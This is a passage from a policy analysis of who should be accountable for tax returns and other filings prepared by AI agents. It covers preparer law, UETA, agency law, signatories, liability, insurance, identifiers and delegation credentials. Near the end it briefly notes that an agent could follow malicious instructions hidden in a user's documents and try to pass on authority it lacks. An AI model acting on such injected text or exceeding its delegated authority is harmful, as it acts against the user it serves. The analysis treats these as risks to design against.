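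This difference has begun to narrow. The Tax Court accepted in 2011 that good-faith reliance on software can support a defence, and in 2025 a federal court in California relied on that decision when it refused to dismiss Huang's claim for a refund of her penalties. The court decided only that her argument was plausible, so she has not yet won. Mock and Shurtz (2014), in *The TurboTax Defense*, called on the Treasury to set out when taxpayers may rely on software. A rule that makes an agent's operator a preparer would raise the same question, because it could strengthen the user's defence as well as give tax authorities someone else to pursue.

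### Four test cases

The tests give different answers for four common kinds of AI help:

| | Run as a business | Makes substantive determinations | Prepares most of the submission | Many submissions by one operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that explains a form | usually | sometimes | rarely | no |
| Paid agent that completes and sends it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open-source agent on the user's own computer | no | yes | yes | no |
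| Agent that a professional uses | yes | yes | often | yes, through its customers |

The money at stake does not separate them, because it depends on the form.

**A general chatbot.** A chatbot that explains what a box on the form means does the same job as the printed instructions. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) notes that AI chatbots can also tailor a reply to the user's situation, and it advises taxpayers not to rely on them alone. If the chatbot tells the designer that half her rent qualifies, the company behind it has arguably prepared that entry, at least if she pays for the service. But the company does not know whether she followed the advice or how much of her tax depends on it, so its signature would add little. A signature would add more if the chatbot gave her a figure for every line, because she would then only be copying the figures onto the form.

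**A paid agent.** When an agent like Instead's completes and sends a return, every test supports requiring a signatory. Perplexity's agent is a better case for checking the rule's wording, because it completes the return but leaves the user to file it. Perplexity still controls how the agent applies the law. According to PYMNTS, the agent relies on tax modules that are updated when the law changes, without retraining the AI model. X failed to make this kind of update in 1983. A rule limited to agents that send the submission would not cover Perplexity's, and would give its competitors a reason to leave filing to the user too.

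**An open-source agent.** The user downloads free software and runs it without an operator. The agent may make every decision on the return, but nobody has been paid, and the volunteers who wrote the code may not know the user exists. If the rule still required a signatory, the user would probably be the only person available, and the user already signs. It seems better to exempt this case but cover any business that runs the same software for customers. The drawback is that a mistake in popular free software could affect as many returns as a mistake in a commercial agent, and no operator would have a list to help find them.

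**A professional's agent.** Under Ruling 85-187, the professional signs, and the software company can still face a penalty for its own errors. In June 2026 the IRS office that disciplines tax practitioners similarly advised that they keep full responsibility for work they produce with AI and must check its facts, citations and calculations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. The office enforces the rules on practice before the IRS, so after *Loving* its guidance presumably does not bind most preparers without credentials.

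The accountant in the 1985 ruling made the substantive decisions before the computer calculated anything. Bramwell's *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* reports that TaxGPT's agent makes the entries itself and flags whatever needs human judgement. Intuit also has a product that fills in returns automatically for professionals, and its *IRS AI oversight is now official* tells them to review, approve and sign each return. An accountant who reads only the flagged items is responsible for many decisions they never considered. That is a reason to keep the software company open to penalties, as the IRS did in 1985, even when a professional has signed the return.

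### How wide the rule should be

If every agent had to name a signatory, an official could conclude from an empty field that either the user worked without an agent or somebody had broken the rule. If a threshold exempted small operators, the field could also be empty because the operator was exempt, and evaders could claim to be small. A rule with no threshold would also cover the minor errors that an agent repeats across many users.

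Requiring a signatory would mainly hurt people who use agents because they cannot afford a professional. Perplexity charges $17 a month, which would hardly pay an accountant to read each return. An operator that had to provide a signatory could raise its price, or stop completing forms and only answer questions. Small operators would have more reason to leave this market, since they have fewer users to share the cost of insurance or review.

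Keeping records is a much smaller burden. In 2008 the IRS estimated that its rules for preparers, which included keeping copies or lists of returns, took each of 684,268 preparers and employers an average of 15.6 hours a year. It allowed about five minutes to copy or record a return, which software can do at almost no cost. The IRS made these estimates in advance, and they do not include the burden of answering for mistakes.

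A wide rule also gives suppliers a reason to relabel their agents' work as the user's own. They could have the user press the last button, or have the agent dictate figures for the user to type. Tax advisers have had similar opportunities, because the regulation generally covers only advice about events that have already happened, and ignores such advice if it takes up less than 5% of the adviser's time on the issue. Several commenters on the 2008 draft suggested a rule against abuse, and the IRS added one for advisers who give advice before the events mainly to avoid being preparers and then confirm it afterwards. A drafter should not copy the 5% test, because an agent might need only a few seconds to make the decision that matters.

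The IRS's old preparer numbers suggest that a threshold might exclude few returns. TIGTA found that half the numbers appeared on fewer than six returns each, so together they could have accounted for at most about 3% of all the returns it counted. A threshold of six would have removed those numbers from the register and kept nearly all the returns. Agents may not follow the same pattern, but commercial software usually has a few large suppliers, which would make the tradeoff even better.

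A threshold based on the number of submissions therefore looks better than one based on the amount of money on each form. It would need an exception for filings where one error can do serious harm, such as asylum applications. Operators below the threshold could still give users a copy of what the agent prepared and keep a list of those users, as the IRS required of the farmers' cooperative.

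## Deciding who answers: the user, a professional, the operator or the developer

A submission could name any of four parties as answerable for its preparation: the user, a professional such as an accountant, the operator or the developer. Naming the agent would not be useful, because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay a fine. American law already attributes what software does to a person or company, but legislators wrote much of that law for programs that followed fixed instructions.

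### How the law attributes what software does

The main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), or UETA. It is a model law, so it takes effect only where a legislature enacts it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has done so. Under UETA, an "electronic agent" is a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. According to the official commentary, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

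Suppose a shop programs its computer to send a purchase order in the shop's name when supplies run low. Under UETA, the order and the signature are the shop's, even though nobody there looked at them. The supplier's side can be automatic too, since Maine's version of UETA, in Counsel Stack's *Maine Statutes*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract without any individual being aware of it.

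Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person to be bound (Justia). Only a "person" who intends to sign can make an electronic signature, and the Act's definition of "person" includes corporations but not software (GovInfo). An operator could therefore sign electronically as a company, although the IRS issues preparer tax identification numbers (PTINs) only to individuals.

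These laws suit the shop, which programs the computer and benefits from the order, but they suit the freelance designer less well. The commissioners' commentary explains that an electronic record belongs to the person "operating or programing the machine", and she does neither when she uses a hosted tax agent. The introduction to the Act, however, says that a machine's actions bind its user, which suggests that she is bound. UETA leaves most of the consequences to other law, so it can help a merchant show that a customer is bound by a purchase without settling whether the operator owes that customer compensation.

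UETA's protection against mistakes is also narrow because it covers only human error. An individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated system can cancel the order if the system gave no chance to correct the error and the buyer acts promptly. If the buyer's own agent makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* predicts that disputes over erroneous purchases by AI shopping agents will start from UETA, while separate rules deal with payments the user never authorised.

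The commissioners foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left the courts to decide the legal consequences.

### What agency law adds

Agency law covers cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. It is most useful for determining what an agent had permission to do, which UETA barely addresses.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the post office would have charged $75. The manager never mentioned FedEx, but the assistant probably had implied authority to use it, because a reasonable person in the same position would have thought so. The same question applies to the designer's instruction to "do my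 taxes". If she mentioned that she works from home, a reasonable preparer might think the job included claiming some rent, but it would not include inventing a home office.

A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and reasonable care. The principal, in turn, can be vicariously liable for harm the agent causes to others, even if the agent departed from instructions, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. The principal can separately be liable for negligent supervision, which is their own failure to train or supervise the agent.

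Scholars disagree about how much of agency law should apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this as the apparent consensus and cites Shawn Bayern's objection that agency law would needlessly complicate the response to unexpected actions by algorithms. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, has urged people to take the legal meaning of "agent" seriously. Kolt suggests reconciling the two views by treating the case for applying agency law as stronger when the software is more autonomous.

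Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to AI agents, partly because software cannot consent to work for anybody. They would instead use that law to list problems for engineers to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority or hiding whom it works for.

A drafter can avoid much of this dispute by treating the operator, not the software, as the agent. A company can agree to act for someone, owe them duties and pay damages. *Mobley v. Workday*, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for this approach. In 2024, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent, but the court did not decide whether it had. The approach also doesn't depend on how autonomous the software is, so the law would not have to change with each new model.

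Agency law also makes an agent personally bound by a contract if the agent doesn't reveal that there is a principal, because the other side could judge only the agent's ability to perform. This encourages agents to say whom they represent. On a tax return, the hidden party is usually the preparer rather than the taxpayer, whose name is on the first page, so the rule would need to be reversed. It could encourage operators to disclose their part in a submission by making them liable for more if they conceal it.

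### The user

The user is the easiest party to find, and for tax returns the law already holds them responsible. They also know some facts that no other party knows. The designer, for example, knows whether she has a room she uses only for work.

A better approval screen would help. The commissioners designed UETA's mistake rule partly to encourage sellers to show a confirmation screen before accepting an order. An agent could similarly list the deductions it had chosen, with the facts behind each one, before the designer approved the return. She would have a fair chance to notice that the agent had counted her kitchen as an office, though she would still be a poor judge of whether it had applied the law correctly.

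Users can usually correct their own tax returns but not anyone else's. If 5,000 users have the same problem, holding each of them responsible gives the operator little reason to fix it, unless enough of them complain or leave.

### The professional

A professional who reads the return can catch errors of law as well as fact, and has a licence at stake. The June 2026 alert on AI from the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (Alert 2026-19) leaves responsibility with the practitioner under the existing rules of conduct, Circular 230. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* goes through the alert rule by rule.

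Practitioners must check the AI's work and understand their tools well enough to recognise likely errors. If they cannot see how a tool reached its answer, relying on that answer in written advice may be unreasonable. Firms need procedures for training staff and vetting outside AI tools, and the people in charge can face discipline if they recklessly fail to provide these procedures.

The alert describes generative AI as able to make discretionary decisions without human interaction, while the UETA commentary describes a tool without a will. Both documents still leave responsibility with a person.

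Under the alert, practitioners should pass on the savings from AI to clients, and billing for time they did not spend may break the rules on fees. This seems fair, but it may make careful review harder. Once an agent does the drafting, most of the remaining work is review, so a client who expects a much lower bill is partly asking for less review. A firm would need to explain what the remaining fee pays for.

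The office oversees people who represent taxpayers, according to Larry's Tax Law's *The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Weighs In on the Proper Use*, so the alert does not cover companies that only sell them software. In The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, a former IRS commissioner lists the division of liability between the signing preparer and the AI vendor as legally unclear. The alert does not resolve this, because it addresses only the preparer's side.

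The US Patent and Trademark Office also requires a human signature. The person named in the signature must enter it personally, so an AI tool cannot sign for a patent attorney. Anyone who presents a paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it, and the office's 2024 guidance on AI confirms that this applies to papers drafted with AI. The signature rule ensures that a person signed, which is easier to verify than whether they read the paper first.

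### The operator

The operator has the most control over repeated errors. It chooses the model, writes the agent's instructions, decides when to update the tax rules the agent uses, and can test the agent on sample returns before the filing season. If it keeps good records, it can also find everyone affected by a fault.

Blycha and colleagues argue that an operator should not be able to defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted a particular mistake, because unpredictability is itself a known risk of deploying an agent. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. An operator that sells a tax agent can foresee that the agent might claim wrong deductions.

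A Canadian tribunal took a similarly practical view in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer he could get a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. As Desai and Riedl recount, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told customers. The case only partly supports making operators answer, because Air Canada was using the chatbot for its own business, whereas in a dispute between the designer and her tax agent's operator, the operator would be working for the person it had misled.

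Operators vary widely in their ability to pay. A large company could cover the losses from a serious error, but a start-up might have closed by the time the IRS examined the designer's return two years later. Some operators would also try to contract out of responsibility. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to resemble those for other software, which disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. A rule that makes the operator responsible should therefore bar it from using its terms to transfer that responsibility back to the user.

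The designer would attest to the facts, since the operator does not know whether the designer really has a home office. The operator can still usefully attest that its agent applies the current rules on rent to the facts users supply, and that it has tested that the agent does so.

### The developer

Leading AI models have relatively few developers. Most are easy to find, and many could pay large claims. A developer is best placed to fix a fault in the model itself, such as a tendency to invent missing figures, which might affect every operator that uses the model.

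The model's developer is in a poor position to vouch for a tax return it has never seen. If the operator forgot to update a depreciation table, the developer could not have prevented the error. A developer that had to sign every submission made with its model might forbid operators from using it for taxes. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may not know who is using it.

Developers should still be liable for their own faults. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had built and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case follows alleged cyberattacks, so its outcome may have little bearing on tax forms. For routine submissions, it seems more workable to hold the operator liable first and let it claim against the developer if the fault lay in the model. The operator has a contract with the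 developer and is more likely than a user to have the logs needed to prove the fault.

The four parties compare as follows:

| | Can prevent the error? | Can be found? | Can pay? | Can attest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | errors of fact | yes | usually only for their own submission | the facts |
| Professional | yes, if they review the work | yes, if they sign | often, within limits | the facts they checked and the law |
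| Operator | most repeated errors | only if it identifies itself | varies greatly | how its agent applies the law |
| Developer | faults in the model | usually | often | how the model was tested |

The operator is the best default signatory for an agent that people use without professional help. When an accountant reviews a tax return, the accountant should sign it, as under the 1985 revenue rulings, and the operator should remain liable for its own errors. In both cases, the user should still vouch for the facts.

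### Whether signatories check what they sign

The main objection to naming a human signatory is that the person may sign without reading. The Tax Adviser's article describes one version of this as "control dilution", in which a firm keeps its formal review process, but AI lets it handle more returns and each one gets less scrutiny. A signatory who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 returns needs about 167 hours, or four working weeks. A firm that bought an agent to save time may not want to spend that much of it on review.

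Court filings are the best test so far of who answers for an AI's work. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign each filing in a federal civil case. By presenting the filing, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. In 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

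The case received enormous publicity, but invented citations kept appearing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about them. It listed 87 cases in May 2025, according to *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two thirds of the cases listed in October were American, according to figures from Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company.

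The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. He also thinks the total is small, all things considered, and that invented citations are not a major problem.

These figures do not measure how often lawyers sign without checking. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may not know how to look up a case. The database covers court decisions, and Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track every fake citation or every use of AI. Some judges may miss a fake citation or let it pass, and many state trial rulings are not searchable. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The early growth partly reflects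 more people using AI and more judges looking for its mistakes. There is no reliable count of AI-assisted filings, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

The figures show that signing a certificate does not by itself make people check. Some lawyers failed to check even after being caught. In June 2026, Masnick described in *ai hallucinations* how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them.

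The signature did give the courts someone to punish. According to Alert 2026-19, as quoted by Current Federal Tax Developments, typical sanctions include payments of several thousand dollars, public censure and compulsory ethics courses. Courts have also removed lawyers from cases, referred them to their licensing bodies and entered default judgments. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

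A signature also means that a court doesn't have to prove AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief with two fictitious citations. The lawyer said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases came from. The court never found out, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). It struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, because lawyers must verify what they file whether or not they use AI. Tax authorities would also benefit considerably, because they would otherwise have to reconstruct what an agent did two years earlier, perhaps with a model that the operator no longer runs.

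The court record is good evidence that a signature makes enforcement easier, but weak evidence that it prevents errors. I expect signatures to prevent fewer errors on tax returns than on briefs. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, and an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do it. Checking whether a freelancer's flat qualifies as a home office takes much longer, and most tax returns have no opposing party to check them.

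A more specific certificate may help. One American state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Such a certificate is harder to sign without thinking than a general promise of reasonable inquiry, and a court can easily tell whether it was false. An accountant could list which entries they had checked. An operator could certify that it had tested its agent against the current year's rules on a given date, and keep the results.

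### A $3 million error

Suppose an operator's agent applies the wrong income limit to a $3,000 tax credit and claims the credit for 1,000 users who gave it correct information but do not qualify. The overclaims total $3 million. Suppose interest and penalties would add $600 to each return, or $600,000 in total.

The $3 million would fall on different people depending on whom the rule made liable for it:

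| Liable party | Who pays the $3 million | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 people pay $3,000 each | the tax authority must find each return |
| Professionals | 20 accountants with 50 clients each pay $150,000 each | each sees only a small part of the pattern |
| Operator | one company pays it all | a small company may be unable to |
| Developer | one company pays it all | the fault was in the operator's tax rules |
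| All of them jointly | whoever the authority pursues, who can then claim from the others | the authority may simply pursue the richest |

If only the users are liable and the tax authority finds 50 of the returns, it recovers $150,000. The public loses the other $2.85 million, unless the authority can use a shared identifier to find the remaining returns.

It makes more sense for each user to repay the $3,000 and for the operator to pay the $600,000 and the cost of correcting the returns. If the operator paid the full $3 million instead, the users would keep credits they were never entitled to. They would also have a reason to choose agents that overclaim, since a mistake in their favour would cost them nothing. The operator could still cover whatever the authority cannot collect from users, which would be another $300,000 if 100 of them had spent the money and could not repay it.

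The answer would be different if the agent had sent $3,000 of each user's money to the wrong supplier. The users would have gained nothing from the error, so the operator should replace the whole sum if nobody can get it back.

Joint responsibility is most useful when one of the parties has disappeared or run out of money. Rule 11 imposes a limited form of it by making a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, except in unusual circumstances. The firm can supervise its lawyers, so making it pay is reasonable. The same reasoning supports joint responsibility for an operator and the accountant it employs. The reasoning is much weaker for a developer whose only connection to the return is supplying the model. If a rule included developers anyway, it could limit their share to losses caused by a fault in the model.

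### Insurance and bonds

Naming an operator achieves little if the operator cannot pay. A small operator with 1,000 subscribers, charging Perplexity's price of $17 a month, would take in $204,000 a year, about a third of the $600,000 it would owe in the example.

One solution is a surety bond, such as the one Werbach proposes for full registration. The bond company pays valid claims up to a fixed limit, then seeks repayment from the operator. California already requires a $5,000 bond from tax preparers who are not lawyers, accountants or enrolled agents. That might compensate one or two clients of a small tax business, but split among 1,000 users it would be $5 each. A bond for AI agents would have to increase with the number of submissions.

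Compulsory liability insurance can provide more cover for a smaller upfront payment, because the insurer does not expect every operator to make a claim. If an error like this one had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, insuring the $600,000 would cost about $12,000 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit, or $12 per user (6% of the subscription). Insuring the whole $3 million would cost $60 per user (29%). Who repays the credits therefore greatly affects what users pay for the agent, including those whose returns are correct.

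Blycha and colleagues leave open whether anyone who deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. They warn that without a practical way to manage and insure the exposure, strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all. Insurers may find the risk difficult to price because one faulty update can produce 1,000 claims in a week, whereas unrelated mistakes by human preparers produce a few claims at a time. Several operators may also use the same model, so an insurer that covers all of them could face their claims at the same time.

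An insurer has a reason to inspect an operator's tests before covering the operator, and to charge more if the tests are poor. This could be a useful check where the tax authority lacks the staff to inspect them itself. The policy would need to cover errors found after the operator has closed, because the IRS may not question a return until years after the agent filed it.

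## Making an identifier that leads back to the responsible party

A tax authority can hold an operator responsible for a tax return only if it can find the operator, preferably from the return itself. For human preparers, the IRS relies on one number, the PTIN, because the person who decided what to claim is also the person the IRS can fine. With an AI agent, the model, the company operating it, the running program and the user are all separate, and an identifier could point to any of them.

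### What the identifier should point to

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and the tools it can use), the running program, and the authority a person or company has delegated to it. None of these is a legal person, so an investigator also needs to know which people and companies are behind them.

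| Identifier points to | How long it stays the same | What an investigator can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | until the developer retrains it | faults that many operators share |
| Operator's service | years, though its settings change often | every return the service prepared |
| One running copy of the agent | minutes or hours | the log of one return |
| User | usually for life | the person who owes the tax |
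| Accountable signatory | usually years | the party to question or fine |

An identifier that names only the model is too broad because it cannot distinguish between two operators that use the same model, even if only one of them has kept its tax rules up to date. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a card does not prove which model an operator is running.

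An identifier for one running copy of an agent is too narrow. An operator may run thousands of copies at once and shut each one down when it finishes a tax return. If the IRS questions the freelance designer's rent deduction two years later, the copy that claimed it will no longer exist, and its identifier will be useful only if the operator kept a log under it.

Suppose an operator sends 200,000 returns in a season, and a faulty update affects the 12,000 sent during one week in February, causing 5,000 of them to wrongly deduct rent. If the IRS searched by the running copy of the agent, it would find one return. Searching by model might turn up millions of returns from many operators, and searching by operator would turn up all 200,000. Adding the release number of the agent's software to the operator search would narrow the results to 12,000, and the IRS could then pick out the returns that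 claim a home office.

The main identifier should therefore belong to the accountable signatory, which for a consumer agent would normally be the operator. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. For filings, the best answer is probably a fixed number for the organisation, plus references to the software that are updated whenever the software changes.

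### Passwords, tokens and signatures

The simplest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the user's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, warns that the agent's actions then look identical to the user's in every log. An investigator cannot tell which of them took an unauthorised action. Many businesses have a similar problem, since Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

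An access token lets the user authorize an agent without sharing a password with it. The user logs in and approves access, and the service issues a string of characters that the agent presents with each request. The service can limit what the token allows and when it expires. People already use OAuth, the most common standard for this, to make connections such as linking a calendar app to an email account.

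Most of these are "bearer" tokens, which Spherical Cow Consulting's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) compares to cash because whoever holds one can usually use it. To make a stolen token less useful, the service can tie it to a cryptographic key and require the agent to prove it also holds the key.

These keys come in pairs. The operator keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. To sign a tax return, its software uses the private key and the contents of the return to calculate a long number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the return. If somebody changes one digit in the return, the check fails, and nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key.

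A public key alone does not identify its owner, because anyone can create a key pair and claim to be a tax company. The receiving body needs a trustworthy list of which key belongs to which operator, and someone has to decide who may join it.

### Authenticated delegation, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a receiving body to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. It relies on a delegation credential, which is a signed digital record of what a specific user has allowed a specific agent to do, and for how long.

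Adapted to the designer's tax return, it could work like this:

1. **The designer proves her identity.** South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account or to a stronger digital identity. A tax return needs the stronger kind, since anybody can open an email account in her name.
2. **She issues a delegation credential.** It names the agent and permits it to prepare and send her 2026 federal return by 15 April 2027. It also bars the agent from changing the bank account that receives her refund.
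3. **The agent signs the return.** It prepares the return and shows it to her. Once she approves, it signs the return with a key that the operator controls and attaches her credential.
4. **The IRS checks the signature.** If the signature matches the operator's public key, the return came from somebody with the operator's private key, and nobody has altered it since.
5. **The IRS checks the credential.** It confirms that the credential is hers and covers this return, that it has not expired, and that she has not revoked it. The IRS should keep the results, because the credential will have expired long before any audit.

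A receiving body that knows the user's limits can enforce them too, so the user does not have to rely only on instructions to the agent. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books flights. A user could type in a card number and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the agent might make a mistake or follow a malicious instruction it finds online. A booking service that knows the budget can refuse any booking that exceeds it.

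A credential can also list what the agent cannot do. In another of their examples, a doctor's agent logs into a medical portal that treats it as having a doctor's full abilities. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat it adds to its diagnosis. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. A tax agent's credential could similarly state that the agent cannot read handwritten receipts.

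South and colleagues intended the credential mainly to tie an agent's actions to its user. It is good evidence that the designer allowed the agent to file, but it does not make anyone else accountable for the rent deduction. A rule that adopted the credential unchanged would leave her as the only accountable party, as Estonia's plan does.

### A sample record for one tax return

A tax authority could fill this gap by requiring the operator to attach a record that also names the signatory. The values below are invented, and the layout is not an IRS format. A "fingerprint" is a short code that software calculates from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code.

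| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Return sent | 2026 federal return, fingerprint 9F3C-71A8 | shows whether anyone has altered it |
| User | the designer's taxpayer number | identifies whose return it is |
| Accountable signatory | operator 20418 | identifies who answers for its preparation |
| Reviewing professional | none | shows that no accountant signed |
| Agent release | 4.2, issued 3 February 2027 | finds returns with the same fault |
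| Model | developer's name and model version | finds faults that operators share |
| Run reference | 7781-0365 | leads to the operator's log of this return |
| Authority | credential 55190, prepare and send only, ends 15 April 2027 | shows what the designer permitted |
| User's approval | 8 February 2027, 14:06, fingerprint 9F3C-71A8 | shows which version she approved |
| Operator's statement | home office rules tested 1 February 2027 | can be compared with the test results |
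| Signature | calculated with the operator's private key | ties the operator to everything above |

The two fingerprints match here, so the agent sent the version the designer approved. If the agent had later changed a figure to clear an error, the fingerprints would differ, and the IRS could reject the return automatically.

In this example, the operator tested its home office rules two days before it issued release 4.2. An investigator who noticed the dates would ask whether the operator had tested the new release or the old one.

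The IRS could check the signature, the fingerprints and the credential as soon as the return arrived. It would have to rely on the operator's statements about the release, the model and the tests until it inspected the operator's records. A rule should therefore require operators to keep those records for at least as long as the IRS can question the return.

### When one agent uses another

The designer's agent might pass some of the work to other agents, asking one to read her bank statements and another to prepare her state return. Each needs some authority, and no agent should be able to pass on more than it received. The agent that reads the statements should not be able to file anything, even if the agent that gave it the work can.

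If an agent could pass on more authority than it has, the designer's limits would give her little protection. Her agent could not change the bank account for her refund, but it could engage another agent and permit that agent to change it. A malicious instruction hidden in one of her documents might be enough to make her agent try this.

Even if no agent can pass on more authority than it received, agents can together spend more than the user allowed. If a user lets an agent spend $500, and it passes a $500 limit to each of three others, those three could spend $1,500 in total. Somebody also has to keep a running total of what all the agents spend.

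Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no deployed standard verifies a delegation chain with several steps. OAuth works well when a user authorises one application, but it has no standard way to follow that authority through a series of agents. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in August, describes the problem in more detail. A bearer token typically has permissions that are fixed when it is issued. Where a system does pass authority along, often only the issuer of the next token enforces the rule against widening it. A receiving body that sees only the last token cannot check the earlier steps for itself.

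The problem is worse when the agents belong to different companies. Each company may issue credentials in its own way, and the receiving body may have no agreement with the company where the chain began. A tax authority might have to decide whether to trust a foreign document-reading company it has never heard of.

A filing rule can avoid much of this by holding the operator that sends the return responsible for every agent it used. The IRS would then need to verify only that the designer authorised that operator. The operator would keep a record of the other agents and could claim against their operators if those agents caused an error. Building contractors usually deal with subcontractors this way, and the rule would not have to wait for a new technical standard. It would work less well if the user, rather than the operator, had chosen and connected the agents.

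### The state of the standards in late 2026

The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. It reports that three of the five exploratory sessions at its July 2026 meeting were about communication and coordination between AI agents. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record strong support at one of these sessions for forming a working group, but not for the scope the organisers had proposed.

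Work on tracing who did what has moved more slowly. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on how to audit agents that act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held an AUDIT session at its next meeting, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda describes an exploratory session, not a working group meeting. It rules out presentations of draft solutions and sets aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible group. A finished standard for auditing a whole chain of agents is therefore probably years away.

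Two existing IETF working groups also met jointly in San Francisco. One maintains OAuth, and the other, WIMSE, works on identifying programs that run across several systems. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that they discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The groups have used the term imprecisely for years, which mattered less when applications did not create other agents to help them.

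In October, Heather Flanagan (2026), who advises on digital identity, found in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. But a receiving body would still have to combine their work. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guidance documents and found that none covers an agent's identity from start to finish. They judged only one ready for production. It is a method for identifying running programs, and it does not cover what those programs are allowed to do.

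NIST's work is at an early stage as well. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens on 15 September. On 27 October, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, turned to the design of identity systems for agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments, but its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists a draft project description as a later step. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".)

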